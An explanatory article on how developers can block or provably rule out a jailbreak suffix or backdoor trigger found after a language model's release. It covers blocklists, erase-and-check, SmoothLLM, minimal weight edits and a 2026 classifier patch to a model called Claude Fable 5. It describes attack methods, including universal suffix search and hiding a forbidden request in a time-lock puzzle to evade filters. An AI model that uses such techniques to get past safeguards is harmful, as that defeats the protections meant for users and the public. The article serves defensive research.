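# Ruling out an adversarial string found after a model is deployed, without retraining from scratch

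## What does it mean to rule out an adversarial string after deployment?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and then deploy them as chatbots and coding assistants. An adversarial string is text that, placed in a model's input, makes the model produce output its developer meant to prevent. People keep finding these strings after release. The developer then needs a patch, which stops the known failure by changing the model's weights, components added to the model, or the filters around it. How large that change must be and what anyone can prove about the result are open problems in AI safety.

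The standard example of an adversarial string is a suffix. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) described an attack that adds text after the user's unchanged request, so that a chatbot answers a request it would normally refuse. The attack uses an automatic search for a suffix that works with any request. Suppose a user finds such a suffix, gets a deployed chatbot to answer one forbidden request with it, and reports it. The developer now knows of one prompt, that request plus the suffix, on which the chatbot fails.

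### The parts a developer can change

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its weights are the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to every input. For each position in the reply, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. At temperature 0, it always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt always gets the same reply. At higher temperatures, it picks tokens at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely.

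What "ruled out" can mean depends on how the model's tokens are sampled. The usual way of converting scores into probabilities gives every token some chance, so under random sampling a patch can make the forbidden reply very unlikely but not impossible, unless the sampler discards unlikely tokens. At temperature 0, the patch either prevents the reply or doesn't. The relevant measure is then the margin, the distance between a model's score and the threshold at which its behaviour changes.

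Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of new examples, which changes its weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains and attaches to the model while the original weights stay fixed. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

The suffix is a jailbreak, meaning an input or technique that gets a model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. A search found this weakness, which nobody had planted. A backdoor trigger is also an adversarial string, but someone planted its effect during training. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, describe adversaries who do this by poisoning the training data. The two kinds of string may look the same to a developer reading a bug report.

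### The question as the Alignment Project poses it

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, launched a fund on 30 July 2025 for research on keeping AI systems to their intended behaviour. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million. The first round grew to more than £27 million for more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, which describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

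UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, published in August 2025, lists problems the institute hoped applicants would take up. Under the heading "New questions where we are not aware of prior work", its section on worst-case robustness considers an adversarial string discovered after deployment. It asks how much more data, or how large a "parameter perturbation", a developer would need to "provably rule it out" without retraining the model from scratch. A parameter perturbation is the difference between the patched and the original weights. Researchers usually measure its overall size with a single number, its norm.

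The entry does not specify the kind of model, what the attacker can do, or what counts as ruling a string out. Work on network repair and model editing gives partial answers, but no known result settles the question for a large language model.

UK AISI doesn't explain why it sets retraining aside, but there are clear reasons to avoid it. UK AISI describes training a current model as taking millions of update steps over billions of parameters and trillions of tokens. The string keeps working until the new model is ready. The new model also needs testing from the beginning, because training runs with identical architectures can produce qualitatively different solutions, and a run that removes one fault may introduce others.

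Retraining would not provide the guarantee either. Training data determine a model's behaviour only on the small fraction of possible inputs they contain, as the same agenda points out, and infinitely many functions agree with the data while differing elsewhere. Suppose the developer adds the reported prompt to the training data, with a refusal as the correct answer. The new model will probably refuse that prompt, but how it will respond to the same suffix after a different request is unknown. If the developer leaves the prompt out, the string may stop working anyway, because the search fitted it to the old weights, but that would be luck and would not prove that the string is ruled out.

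A planted backdoor may be impossible to detect before the system meets its trigger, according to UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, another part of the agenda. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) therefore studies a defender who has a particular input and must decide whether it activates the backdoor. A developer with a confirmed report already knows that the string does, but still has to remove the backdoor. UK AISI lists as a research problem whether further training can do this at all.

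Developers regularly patch their models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that reporting one is too hard. They dispute Google's view that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Part of this disagreement may arise because "fix" can refer to very different results.

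### Four targets for a patch

Suppose the reported prompt is a request for malware followed by a 20-token suffix. The developer's minimum goal is the **exact-input target**, which requires the patch to stop only that complete prompt. Fine-tuning the model until it refuses the prompt would meet this target, and a single run at temperature 0 is enough to check it. But the user can keep the suffix, ask about explosives instead, and perhaps get an answer. This should be expected if the suffix is universal, because the search selected it to work with any request.

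Under the **any-context target**, the patch must stop the string whatever text surrounds it. A rule that rejects every prompt containing those 20 tokens in that order does this without changing the model's weights. The rule fails if someone changes one token and the altered suffix still works.

A **neighbourhood target** covers the known string and all strings within a stated distance of it, for example every suffix that differs from it in at most two tokens. The claim also depends on the surrounding text, because a guarantee for the neighbourhood of one complete prompt does not cover the same suffix after a different request.

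An attacker who restarts the search from another starting point may find a suffix that shares no tokens with the reported one. Only the **attack-class target** covers this case, because it requires the patch to stop every string made by the same technique. Some kinds of patch may be unable to meet this target. Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models no efficient prompt filter exists. The weaker reading of the target covers only the strings the technique produced against the old model, which are a fixed set. The stronger reading covers an adaptive attacker, who searches for new strings against the patched system, so every change to the patch also changes the strings it has to stop.

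The choice of target matters a lot in practice, because a patch that removes one string can leave an attacker many others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques.

### A formal statement

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, uses a convenient notation for rare failures. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* treats a model at temperature 0 as a function M from strings of tokens to the next token, and adds a detector C that returns 1 when the output is of the kind one is worried about. Extend this from single tokens to whole replies, and write M(x; θ) for the reply of a model with weights θ to the prompt x. The reported string s arrived inside a prompt x₀ for which C(M(x₀; θ)) = 1. The developer looks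 for a change Δ to the weights that satisfies two conditions:

- C(M(x; θ + Δ)) = 0 for every prompt x in a set S, which contains x₀;
- M(x; θ + Δ) = M(x; θ) for every prompt x in a protected set P.

The first condition makes the patched model safe on S. The second requires locality, meaning that the patch leaves behaviour on other inputs unchanged. Among changes that satisfy both, the developer wants one with a small norm ‖Δ‖.

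In the version with data, the developer chooses a set D of extra examples, and a training procedure T turns the old weights θ into new weights T(θ, D), which must meet the same two conditions. The developer now tries to keep the number of examples in D small. An answer must also specify T, because a thousand passes over one example can move the weights further than one pass over a thousand examples.

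Each of the four targets is a different choice of S. The sizes below assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the 20-token suffix, and only 30 tokens of other text before it.

| Target | The set S | Size in the suffix case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | x₀ alone | 1 prompt |
| Any context | every prompt that contains s | about 10¹⁵⁰ prompts |
| Neighbourhood | every prompt that contains s or a string within two token changes of it | about 1.9 trillion suffixes, each in any of those contexts |
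| Attack class | every prompt the technique can produce | no general formula; for an adaptive attacker it depends on Δ |

Nobody can run a model on 10¹⁵⁰ prompts, so a proof that covers more than the exact input has to rest on an argument about the weights or the system around them.

Without the protected set P, the problem would be trivial, since a model that refuses everything is safe on any S. Much of the difficulty is in choosing P. If P is a few hundred test prompts, a patch can preserve the model's behavior on all of them and still damage it elsewhere. If P includes every prompt outside S, the patched model must match the original exactly on all of them, which is very hard to achieve when changing weights that the model uses for everything. A workable compromise is to allow the two models to differ on a small share of ordinary prompts, and to state that share.

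S and P can also conflict. For example, a security researcher may paste the suffix into the chat and ask what it is. That prompt belongs to S under the any-context target, but the first condition permits a helpful answer, because a harmless explanation is not output the developer meant to prevent. The crude rule that rejects every prompt containing the suffix would still reject this one.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* formally defines a backdoor as a change to a function that must alter its output on the trigger but may alter it on at most a share ε of inputs. A developer trying to rule out only one exact input wants nearly the same kind of change, with a refusal replacing the harmful reply. Techniques for planting a backdoor without detection are therefore also evidence about how few other inputs a patch can affect.

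### Cost, guarantee and side effects

Any claim about a patch should state what the fix requires, measured by the norm of the weight change, the number of added examples, or the computing and delay involved. It should also specify the set S on which the patched model is claimed to be safe, the kind of evidence for that claim, and how the patch changes behaviour on P.

In June 2026, Anthropic made a narrow attack-class patch to its model Claude Fable 5, targeting one reported technique. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model so that it identified software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, an improved safety classifier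 trained to block the reported behaviour. The company announced it on 30 June and reopened access the next day. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging.

The 99% was measured on a set of test inputs. How well it applies to other inputs depends on how hard the testers tried to find failures. Anthropic makes no stronger claim, and considers it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks.

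A statistical bound goes further because it extends from a random sample to the distribution it was drawn from. If 1,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no failure, the failure rate on that distribution is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But the bound depends on the prompts being drawn at random. UK AISI's alignment team notes in its research agenda that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed, whereas the worst case for safety is an advanced model that controls where they fall. A human attacker who picks the prompts creates a similar difficulty. If the patched model fails on only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the 10¹⁵⁰ prompts in the table, no feasible random sample would reveal a failure, yet 10⁵⁰ failing prompts would remain for an attacker to search for.

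"Provably" requires a proof that covers every member of S, including the ones an attacker would choose. The proof holds only under its premises, so a theorem about a small image classifier does not carry over to a language model, and a theorem about two changed tokens does not cover three. A proof also needs a precise definition of the forbidden output. This is easy to give when the output is one particular token, and much harder when C has to recognise harmful advice in any wording. If C is a trained classifier, the theorem shows only that C will not classify the reply as harmful.

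## Can the string be blocked without changing the model's weights?

A developer who controls every route to the model can block the reported string, but only that string, without changing the model's weights. The developer puts a program in front of the model to compare each prompt with a list of forbidden strings and return a fixed refusal when it finds one. This blocklist needs no weight change or training examples, so Δ is zero and D is empty in the notation above.

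The program rejects only the prompt x₀ under the exact-input target, and every prompt containing the suffix s under the any-context target. A rejected prompt never reaches the model, so the user gets the fixed refusal, which is harmless. Every other prompt reaches the unchanged model and gets the same reply as before, so locality holds exactly outside the blocked set. This proof applies to models of any size or design.

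A filter can block the string only if every prompt passes through it. This is realistic for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download. The filter must also check the same text that the model processes. Many products assemble the model's input from earlier messages, web pages and uploaded files, so a filter that reads only the latest message will miss a string that arrives in a file. The model may also write the string while decoding a file, so the filter has to check the model's output too.

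### Variants of a listed string

A plain blocklist is only guaranteed to catch exact copies of the adversarial string s, so a single extra space can defeat it. Text normalisation catches the simplest variants by applying a fixed rule ν that converts different spellings of a text into one form, for example by lower-casing letters, collapsing repeated spaces and removing invisible characters. The program then rejects a prompt x whenever ν(x) contains ν(s), so the guarantee covers every string with the same normal form as s. If s has 60 letters, lower-casing alone covers 2⁶⁰ spellings, about a billion billion, with one comparison.

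A filter that normalises text before matching catches only the variants its rule covers. Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, defines several normal forms, but all of them keep the Latin letter "a" distinct from the Cyrillic letter that looks identical, so the developer needs a separate table of lookalikes. It is also safer to use the normalised text only for the comparison and give the model the original, because one of the Unicode forms turns 10² into 102, which could make the model's arithmetic wrong.

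Approximate matching also meets the neighbourhood target. The program compares s with every 20-token window of the prompt and rejects the prompt if any window differs from s in at most two positions. A 50-token prompt has 31 such windows, so checking it for all 1.9 trillion suffixes in the earlier table takes 620 token comparisons. If the suffix is gibberish, the program will reject hardly any innocent prompts. A short jailbreak in ordinary English is much harder to block without rejecting innocent prompts, because they may contain the same words.

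So on a hosted model, a few lines of code can meet three of the four targets, but they can't stop a suffix that nobody has reported yet.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety Against Adversarial Prompting*, described a filter with a guarantee against unknown suffixes. It needs a safety classifier and a number d, the longest suffix the developer wants to cover. The procedure, called erase-and-check, is simple:

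1. Run the classifier on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the classifier on the remainder, then delete the last two tokens and do the same, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Block the prompt if the classifier flagged any of these texts. Otherwise pass the original prompt to the model.

Suppose an attacker appends a suffix α of l tokens to a harmful request P, where l is at most d. When the procedure deletes the last l tokens of P + α, only P remains. If the classifier flags P, the procedure blocks P + α, whatever α contains and however it was produced. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes of exactly 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the classifier cover all of them.

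The same reasoning works for a classifier whose answer to the same prompt can vary. If it flags P with probability p, the procedure blocks P + α with probability at least p, since one flag is enough to block a request. Averaging over a collection of harmful requests gives the certificate that the procedure's accuracy on requests with any suffix up to length d is at least the classifier's accuracy on the same requests without a suffix.

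The developer therefore only has to measure the classifier on clean requests. When Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the classifier, it flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they fine-tuned for the task, flagged every harmful request in its test set.

These figures are averages over bluntly worded requests. The certificate doesn't cover requests that the classifier misses in their clean form, or attacks that reword the request instead of adding tokens. A developer with a bug report can test the reported request directly instead of relying on an average. If a deterministic classifier flags the reported malware request without a suffix, the certificate rules out every suffix of up to d tokens after that request, including those an adaptive attacker has yet to find. For that one request, this comes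 close to the attack-class target.

### What the extra checks cost

Erase-and-check can flag a harmless prompt if its beginning looks harmful on its own. For example, deleting the last few tokens of "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" leaves "How do I kill a child", which a classifier may well flag. With Llama 2 and d = 20, erase-and-check passed 94% of safe prompts. The DistilBERT version did better, partly because Kumar and colleagues included truncated safe prompts in its training data.

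The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. Against one inserted block, the procedure has to try deleting every run of up to d neighbouring tokens. Against tokens scattered through the prompt, it has to try every subset of up to d tokens. For a prompt of n tokens the cost is:

| Where the attacker may add up to d tokens | Growth in checks | Deletions to try for n = 50, d = 20 |
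|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | about n × d | 810 |
| Scattered anywhere | about nᵈ | about 114 trillion |

In a 10,000-token document, allowing for even one block anywhere requires about 200,000 checks. More checks also mean more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, and its errors were independent, 20 deletions would block about 2% of harmless prompts and 810 would block more than half. Errors on overlapping texts tend to occur together, so the real rates should be lower, but they would still rise with the number of checks.

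With Llama 2 as the classifier, Kumar and colleagues tested insertions of at most 12 tokens and scattered additions of at most three. The faster DistilBERT version handled insertions of up to 30 tokens, took less than half a second per prompt, and labeled more than 99% of safe prompts as safe. But those safe prompts averaged about 15 tokens and never exceeded 33, while a coding assistant may read thousands of tokens. They also tested a faster variant that checks a random 20% of the remainders. It caught more than 90% of prompts from a standard suffix search, but it has no certificate, because it may skip the deletion that removes the adversarial string.

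A developer who knows the string s can avoid most of this computation by searching for s, deleting it wherever it occurs, and running the classifier once on what is left. This would also let through a security researcher's question about what the suffix is, since the question is harmless without s. However, the guarantee now depends on the classifier, which the blocklist did not need.

### SmoothLLM and random changes

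Erase-and-check can label a prompt harmful on the strength of a single flag because attackers want harmful prompts to look safe and have no reason to make safe prompts look harmful. An older method, randomised smoothing, takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Kumar and colleagues proved that a vote over the same d deletions could cover suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. If the suffix has l tokens, the original prompt and the first l − 1 remainders still contain part of it, and an attacker may be able to make the classifier pass all of them. That gives the attacker l votes out of d + 1, which is a majority once l exceeds d/2.

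SmoothLLM, described in a chapter of Robey (2024), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, takes a vote among the model's replies. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. It then checks which replies are jailbroken and returns one that agrees with the majority. The idea is that a few typos will break a suffix found by automatic search but leave an ordinary request readable.

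The certificate assumes that an attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once k or more characters of the suffix have changed. The probability that a random change alters at least k of those characters can then be found by counting, and the binomial formula gives the chance that the attack fails on most copies.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. The success rates of both a suffix search and an attack that writes fluent prompts declined exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The paper proposes assuming instead that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. Even a moderate ε weakens the guarantee considerably. Suppose SmoothLLM uses 11 copies, and each has a 90% chance of receiving k changes. Under the strict assumption, the attack wins the vote about 0.03% of the time.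 With ε = 0.2, each copy is guaranteed only a 72% chance of defeating the attack, and the bound on the attacker's success rises to about 5.8%. At that rate, an attacker who can resubmit the prompt would need about 17 attempts on average.

For a known string, the developer can measure how fast its success declines and put that estimate into the formula. For unknown strings, ε is a guess about what attackers will find, and attackers can search for suffixes that still work when typos are added.

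Certified filters have improved since then. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that deletes random parts of the user's text but keeps the fixed instructions around it. Its certificate covers every variant within a stated number of changes. On Llama 3, the method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. The 1.2% was measured on particular attacks and is separate from the certificate. The method changes the model's weights, because it fine-tunes the model to cope with missing text. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) extends certification from single prompts to whole conversations.

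### A limit on filters weaker than the model

All of these certificates need something that recognises harm once the adversarial string no longer hides it. The impossibility result mentioned earlier, from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), applies to this requirement.

In Ball and colleagues' setting, the developer may query the model while training the filter, but the deployed filter cannot fully read the model's weights. The filter must accept ordinary prompts with high probability and run much faster than the model. They defend the speed requirement on practical grounds, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and someone would then have to align the filter.

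The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that is quick to create and slow to solve. The creator picks two secret primes p and q, then publishes their product n and a number r. The solver has to square r modulo n, t times in a row. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2ᵗ modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent 1,024 reduces to 4 modulo 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Without the primes, the only known way is to do the squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a large t.

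An attacker creates such a puzzle, uses its solution as a key to encrypt a forbidden request, and hides both in an innocent-looking prompt. To write the prompt, the attacker uses a program that generates text by choosing words with random bits, and replaces those bits with the puzzle and the encrypted request. Because both look random, no fast test can distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the bits, does the squarings, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter doesn't have enough time to decrypt the request.

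The result assumes that nobody can shortcut the squarings, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. Two further theorems remove the limit on the filter's speed and show that an attacker can get past every filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of efficient computation. These theorems require the model to contain a secret key that the attacker also has, or one that matches a public key the attacker uses. Such a model would resemble one with a planted backdoor.

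Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they note that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses, such as the more than $60 million lost in the 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts. Their argument is a fair reason not to promise that a small filter will protect every model. It is weak evidence about a particular chatbot, since ordinary training doesn't aim to make a model solve puzzles hidden in its prompts. A milder version of the problem is realistic, though, because a large model may be able to decode text that a small classifier cannot.

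A single known string is still easy to block. The theorem concerns a source of fresh prompts, each with its own primes, and assumes that ordinary prompts are varied enough to hide them. Once someone reports one of these prompts, a blocklist can stop it with one comparison, and the developer can take a week to solve its puzzle offline. The next prompt from the same source will look completely different. The impossibility result therefore applies to the attack-class target, and the blocklist's guarantees still hold.

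It also doesn't apply to erase-and-check when the attacker adds tokens to a request the classifier can already recognise, which is the case its certificate covers. In the puzzle construction, the forbidden request never appears in readable form, so deleting tokens won't reveal it.

Filtering the output avoids some of these difficulties. Ball and colleagues prove that this can also fail, even when the filter has more computing power than the model, but only where the harm is hard to recognise from the reply. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. If the detector C from the formal statement is a program the developer can run, the developer can simply apply it to every complete reply and withhold those it flags. The first condition then holds for every prompt and every attacker. The remaining difficulty is making C catch what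 people actually consider harmful without withholding too many good replies.

### The Claude Fable 5 patch

Anthropic faced that trade-off when it patched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after the Amazon report described a way past the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. Along with Fable 5, it had released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

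Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the export controls of 12 June required a licence to export both models and for foreign nationals to use them inside the United States. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

Officials described the bypass as a serious threat. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Others said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the issue serious but thought it "should be easily resolved", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

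Anthropic disagreed about the severity. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration had found a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. In later tests, Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit the report demonstrated.

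Most outside experts who spoke publicly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed the Amazon report at the company's request, argued that the behaviour was valuable for defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter opposing the controls and saying that Fable's abilities in this area were not unique. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner accepted that export limits on AI models might sometimes be justified, but criticised the lack of a transparent process.

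The public evidence favours the narrower assessment. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but it named the models that reproduced the findings, and other people can test them. Unnamed officials claimed that the workaround unlocked everything, but they offered no comparable technical detail.

Anthropic still patched the model. When the new classifier blocks a request, the company notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company says the technique still works in a small fraction of cases, but the information in those replies may be too vague to help an attacker. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

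The government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

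Moussouris had predicted that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defenders, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The 99% block rate is evidence against the first claim, but the extra false alarms support the second. Anthropic says its classifiers are not intended to block debugging, so blocking it is a failure of locality by the company's own standard.

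The false alarms occur because Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a bypass that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only low-risk material. It made this buffer larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that a classifier's boundary always remains exploitable, but that developers can make attacks much harder.

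A threshold is easy to change later. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained a separate biology classifier so that it flagged far fewer harmless requests while still generally catching harmful ones. A handful of reported attacks may be too few to train such a classifier, and attackers will adapt to whatever boundary it learns.

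## How small a change to the weights is enough to change one answer?

If anyone can download a model and run it without the filter, a patch has to change the weights. For a very simple model, a few lines of algebra give the smallest weight change that alters one answer. The same algebra underlies ROME and AlphaEdit, two well-known methods for editing language models.

### The smallest change to a linear score

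Suppose a model turns each input x into a feature vector φ(x), a list of numbers, and computes the score f(x) = θ·φ(x) by multiplying each feature by its weight in θ and adding the results. The model answers the request if the score is positive and refuses if it is negative. The bad string s has a score of m, and the developer wants to lower it to −γ or below, so that the refusal has some margin.

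A change Δ in the weights moves this score by Δ·φ(s), which must therefore be at most −(m + γ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. So every patch that works satisfies

‖Δ‖ ≥ (m + γ) / ‖φ(s)‖.

The patch Δ = −(m + γ)φ(s)/‖φ(s)‖² has exactly this length, so no smaller patch exists. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to φ(s), so the patch points that way.

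If θ = (2, −1), φ(s) = (3, 4) and γ = 1, the score of s is 2×3 − 1×4 = 2, and φ(s) has length 5. The score must fall by 3 to reach −1, so the smallest change is Δ = (−0.36, −0.48), which has norm 3/5 = 0.6. The new score is 2 − 1.08 − 1.92 = −1.

This patch meets only the exact-input target. The same suffix after a different request might have features (3, 2) and a score of 4. The patch lowers that score to 1.96, so the model still answers. The any-context target adds one such inequality for every text that could surround the suffix.

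The last layer of a language model scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's weight vector with h, the feature vector of the text so far. Suppose the first token of the harmful reply leads the first token of a refusal by m. Changing both tokens' weights can put the refusal token ahead by γ with a total norm of (m + γ)/(√2‖h‖), about 30% less than changing one token's weights alone. But if the patch only lowers the score of "Sure", the model may start with "Certainly" instead. At every position in the reply, the refusal's token has to outrank every other token, and each requirement adds a linear inequality. As Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) point out in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, finding the best change to a linear last layer is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

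### The price of protecting other inputs

The patch above also changes the scores of harmless prompts. The score of a prompt with features (1, 0) drops from 2 to 1.64. If the developer wants this score to stay at 2, the first entry of Δ must be zero. The second entry alone must then produce the required change in the adversarial string's score, so Δ = (0, −0.75) and the norm rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

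In general, the developer can split φ(s) into a weighted sum of the protected feature vectors and a remainder r perpendicular to all of them. The developer can use only r to lower the score, so the smallest norm becomes (m + γ)/‖r‖. In the example, r = (0, 4), so the smallest norm is 3/4.

The smallest patch grows quickly as a harmless prompt gets closer to the bad one. A security researcher's question about the suffix might have features (3, 3.9). Keeping that question's score fixed leaves a remainder of length 0.06, so the smallest patch has a norm of about 49, more than 80 times the original.

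If r is zero, no patch exists. Suppose the developer protects both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Since (3, 4) is three times the first vector plus four times the second, the score of s always equals three times the first protected score plus four times the second, so it can't change if they don't. In mathematical terms, φ(s) lies in the span of the protected features. The developer can change the score of s only by letting a protected score change too, and here at least one of the two has to move by at least 3/7, or about 0.43.

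At most d feature vectors with d entries each can be linearly independent. In a language model, d is typically a few thousand, so a few thousand sufficiently varied protected prompts can rule out every exact patch to a linear last layer.

### From a linear score to a neural network

The score of a neural network isn't linear in its weights, but for small changes it is often nearly so. Write g(x) for the gradient, the list of rates at which the score of x changes as each weight changes. Then

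f(x; θ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + g(x)·Δ.

The gradient now replaces the feature vector, and the estimated smallest patch has norm (m + γ)/‖g(s)‖. The developer has many more directions to choose from than with the last layer alone, because g(s) has one entry for every weight in the model. Protecting a few thousand prompts leaves billions of directions free. But similar prompts can have nearly parallel gradients, in which case changing the answer to one while protecting the other still requires a large patch.

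The linear estimate can be too small, as a network with two weights shows. Let f(x) = w₁w₂x, with both weights equal to 1 and x = 2, so the score is 2. The gradient with respect to the weights is (2, 2). To reach −1, the linear formula subtracts 0.75 from each weight, a change of norm 1.06. The actual score after this patch is 0.25 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.125, so the model still answers. The smallest change that reaches −1 has norm 1.41, a third more than the estimate, and it moves the two weights in opposite directions.

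The error of the approximation is at most ½H‖Δ‖², where H is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. In the example, H is 2 and the error bound is 1.125, exactly the amount by which the patch missed. The formula is reliable only if this error bound is small compared with m + γ. A developer can instead take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, as fine-tuning does. This also fails in the example, because the two weights shrink together towards zero, where the score and its gradient are both 0.

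Many networks also contain abrupt changes of slope. The common ReLU function passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so each hidden unit is on for some inputs and off for others. Sotoudeh and Thakur give an example in which raising one weight from 1 to 2 moves the input at which a unit switches from 1 to 0.5. An input at 0.75 then falls under a different linear rule, and the gradient at the old weights couldn't have shown this. If a unit is off for the bad prompt, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, so changing them has no effect in the linear formula. A larger change might switch the unit on and correct the answer.

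### Lower bounds on any patch

The linear estimate can be too small or too large, but a bound on the score's sensitivity to the weights gives a guaranteed minimum patch size. If the score of the bad prompt changes by at most L for each unit of change in the weights, then L is a Lipschitz constant of the score in the weights, and every successful patch must satisfy ‖Δ‖ ≥ (m + γ)/L. For the linear score, L equals ‖φ(s)‖, and the bound equals the exact answer found above.

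In a network with several layers, no single L holds for all weights, because large weights in one layer amplify changes in another. The developer therefore has to choose a radius R and bound the sensitivity within it. In the two-weight example, L is at most 4.23 for changes of norm up to 0.7. Such a change can move the score by at most 0.7 × 4.23 = 2.96, just short of the required 3, so no patch of norm 0.7 or less works. This lower bound is correct, but it is only about half the true minimum of 1.41.

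Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, developed a way to compute such bounds for image classifiers. They wanted to guarantee that a classifier keeps its answer when someone tampers with its weights or rounds them to save memory. For a given image, their certificate is a number ε such that the classifier's answer stays the same if no weight changes by more than ε. Any patch that changes this answer must therefore change at least one weight by more than ε. Since the Euclidean norm of a change is at least as large as the size of its largest entry, ε is also a lower bound on ‖Δ‖.

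Finding the largest valid ε is infeasible for all but tiny networks, so Weng and colleagues look for a smaller one that they can prove is valid. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and carry the upper and lower limits forward through the layers. If the lower limit on the current answer's score exceeds the upper limit on every other answer's score, the certificate holds for that ε. They search for the largest ε that passes this test.

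To test how tight the certified bounds were, they were compared with a real attack that alters one layer's weights so that the model misclassifies chosen images but its other answers stay the same. The attack is essentially a malicious patch. For the last layer of a 10-layer classifier of handwritten digits, the certified bound was 0.0083, and the attack changed weights by up to 0.073, about nine times as much. Three layers earlier, the bound was 0.000002 and the attack's largest change was 0.042, a ratio of 21,000.

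Weng and colleagues suggest that earlier layers are more vulnerable, and the attack did need somewhat smaller weight changes there. But the size of the change it needed fell by less than half, while the size certified as safe fell about 4,000-fold. Most of the drop in the certified size must come from the straight-line approximation, which gets looser with every layer. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) likewise follows weight changes through the layers to bound how much those changes can reduce a classifier's margin.

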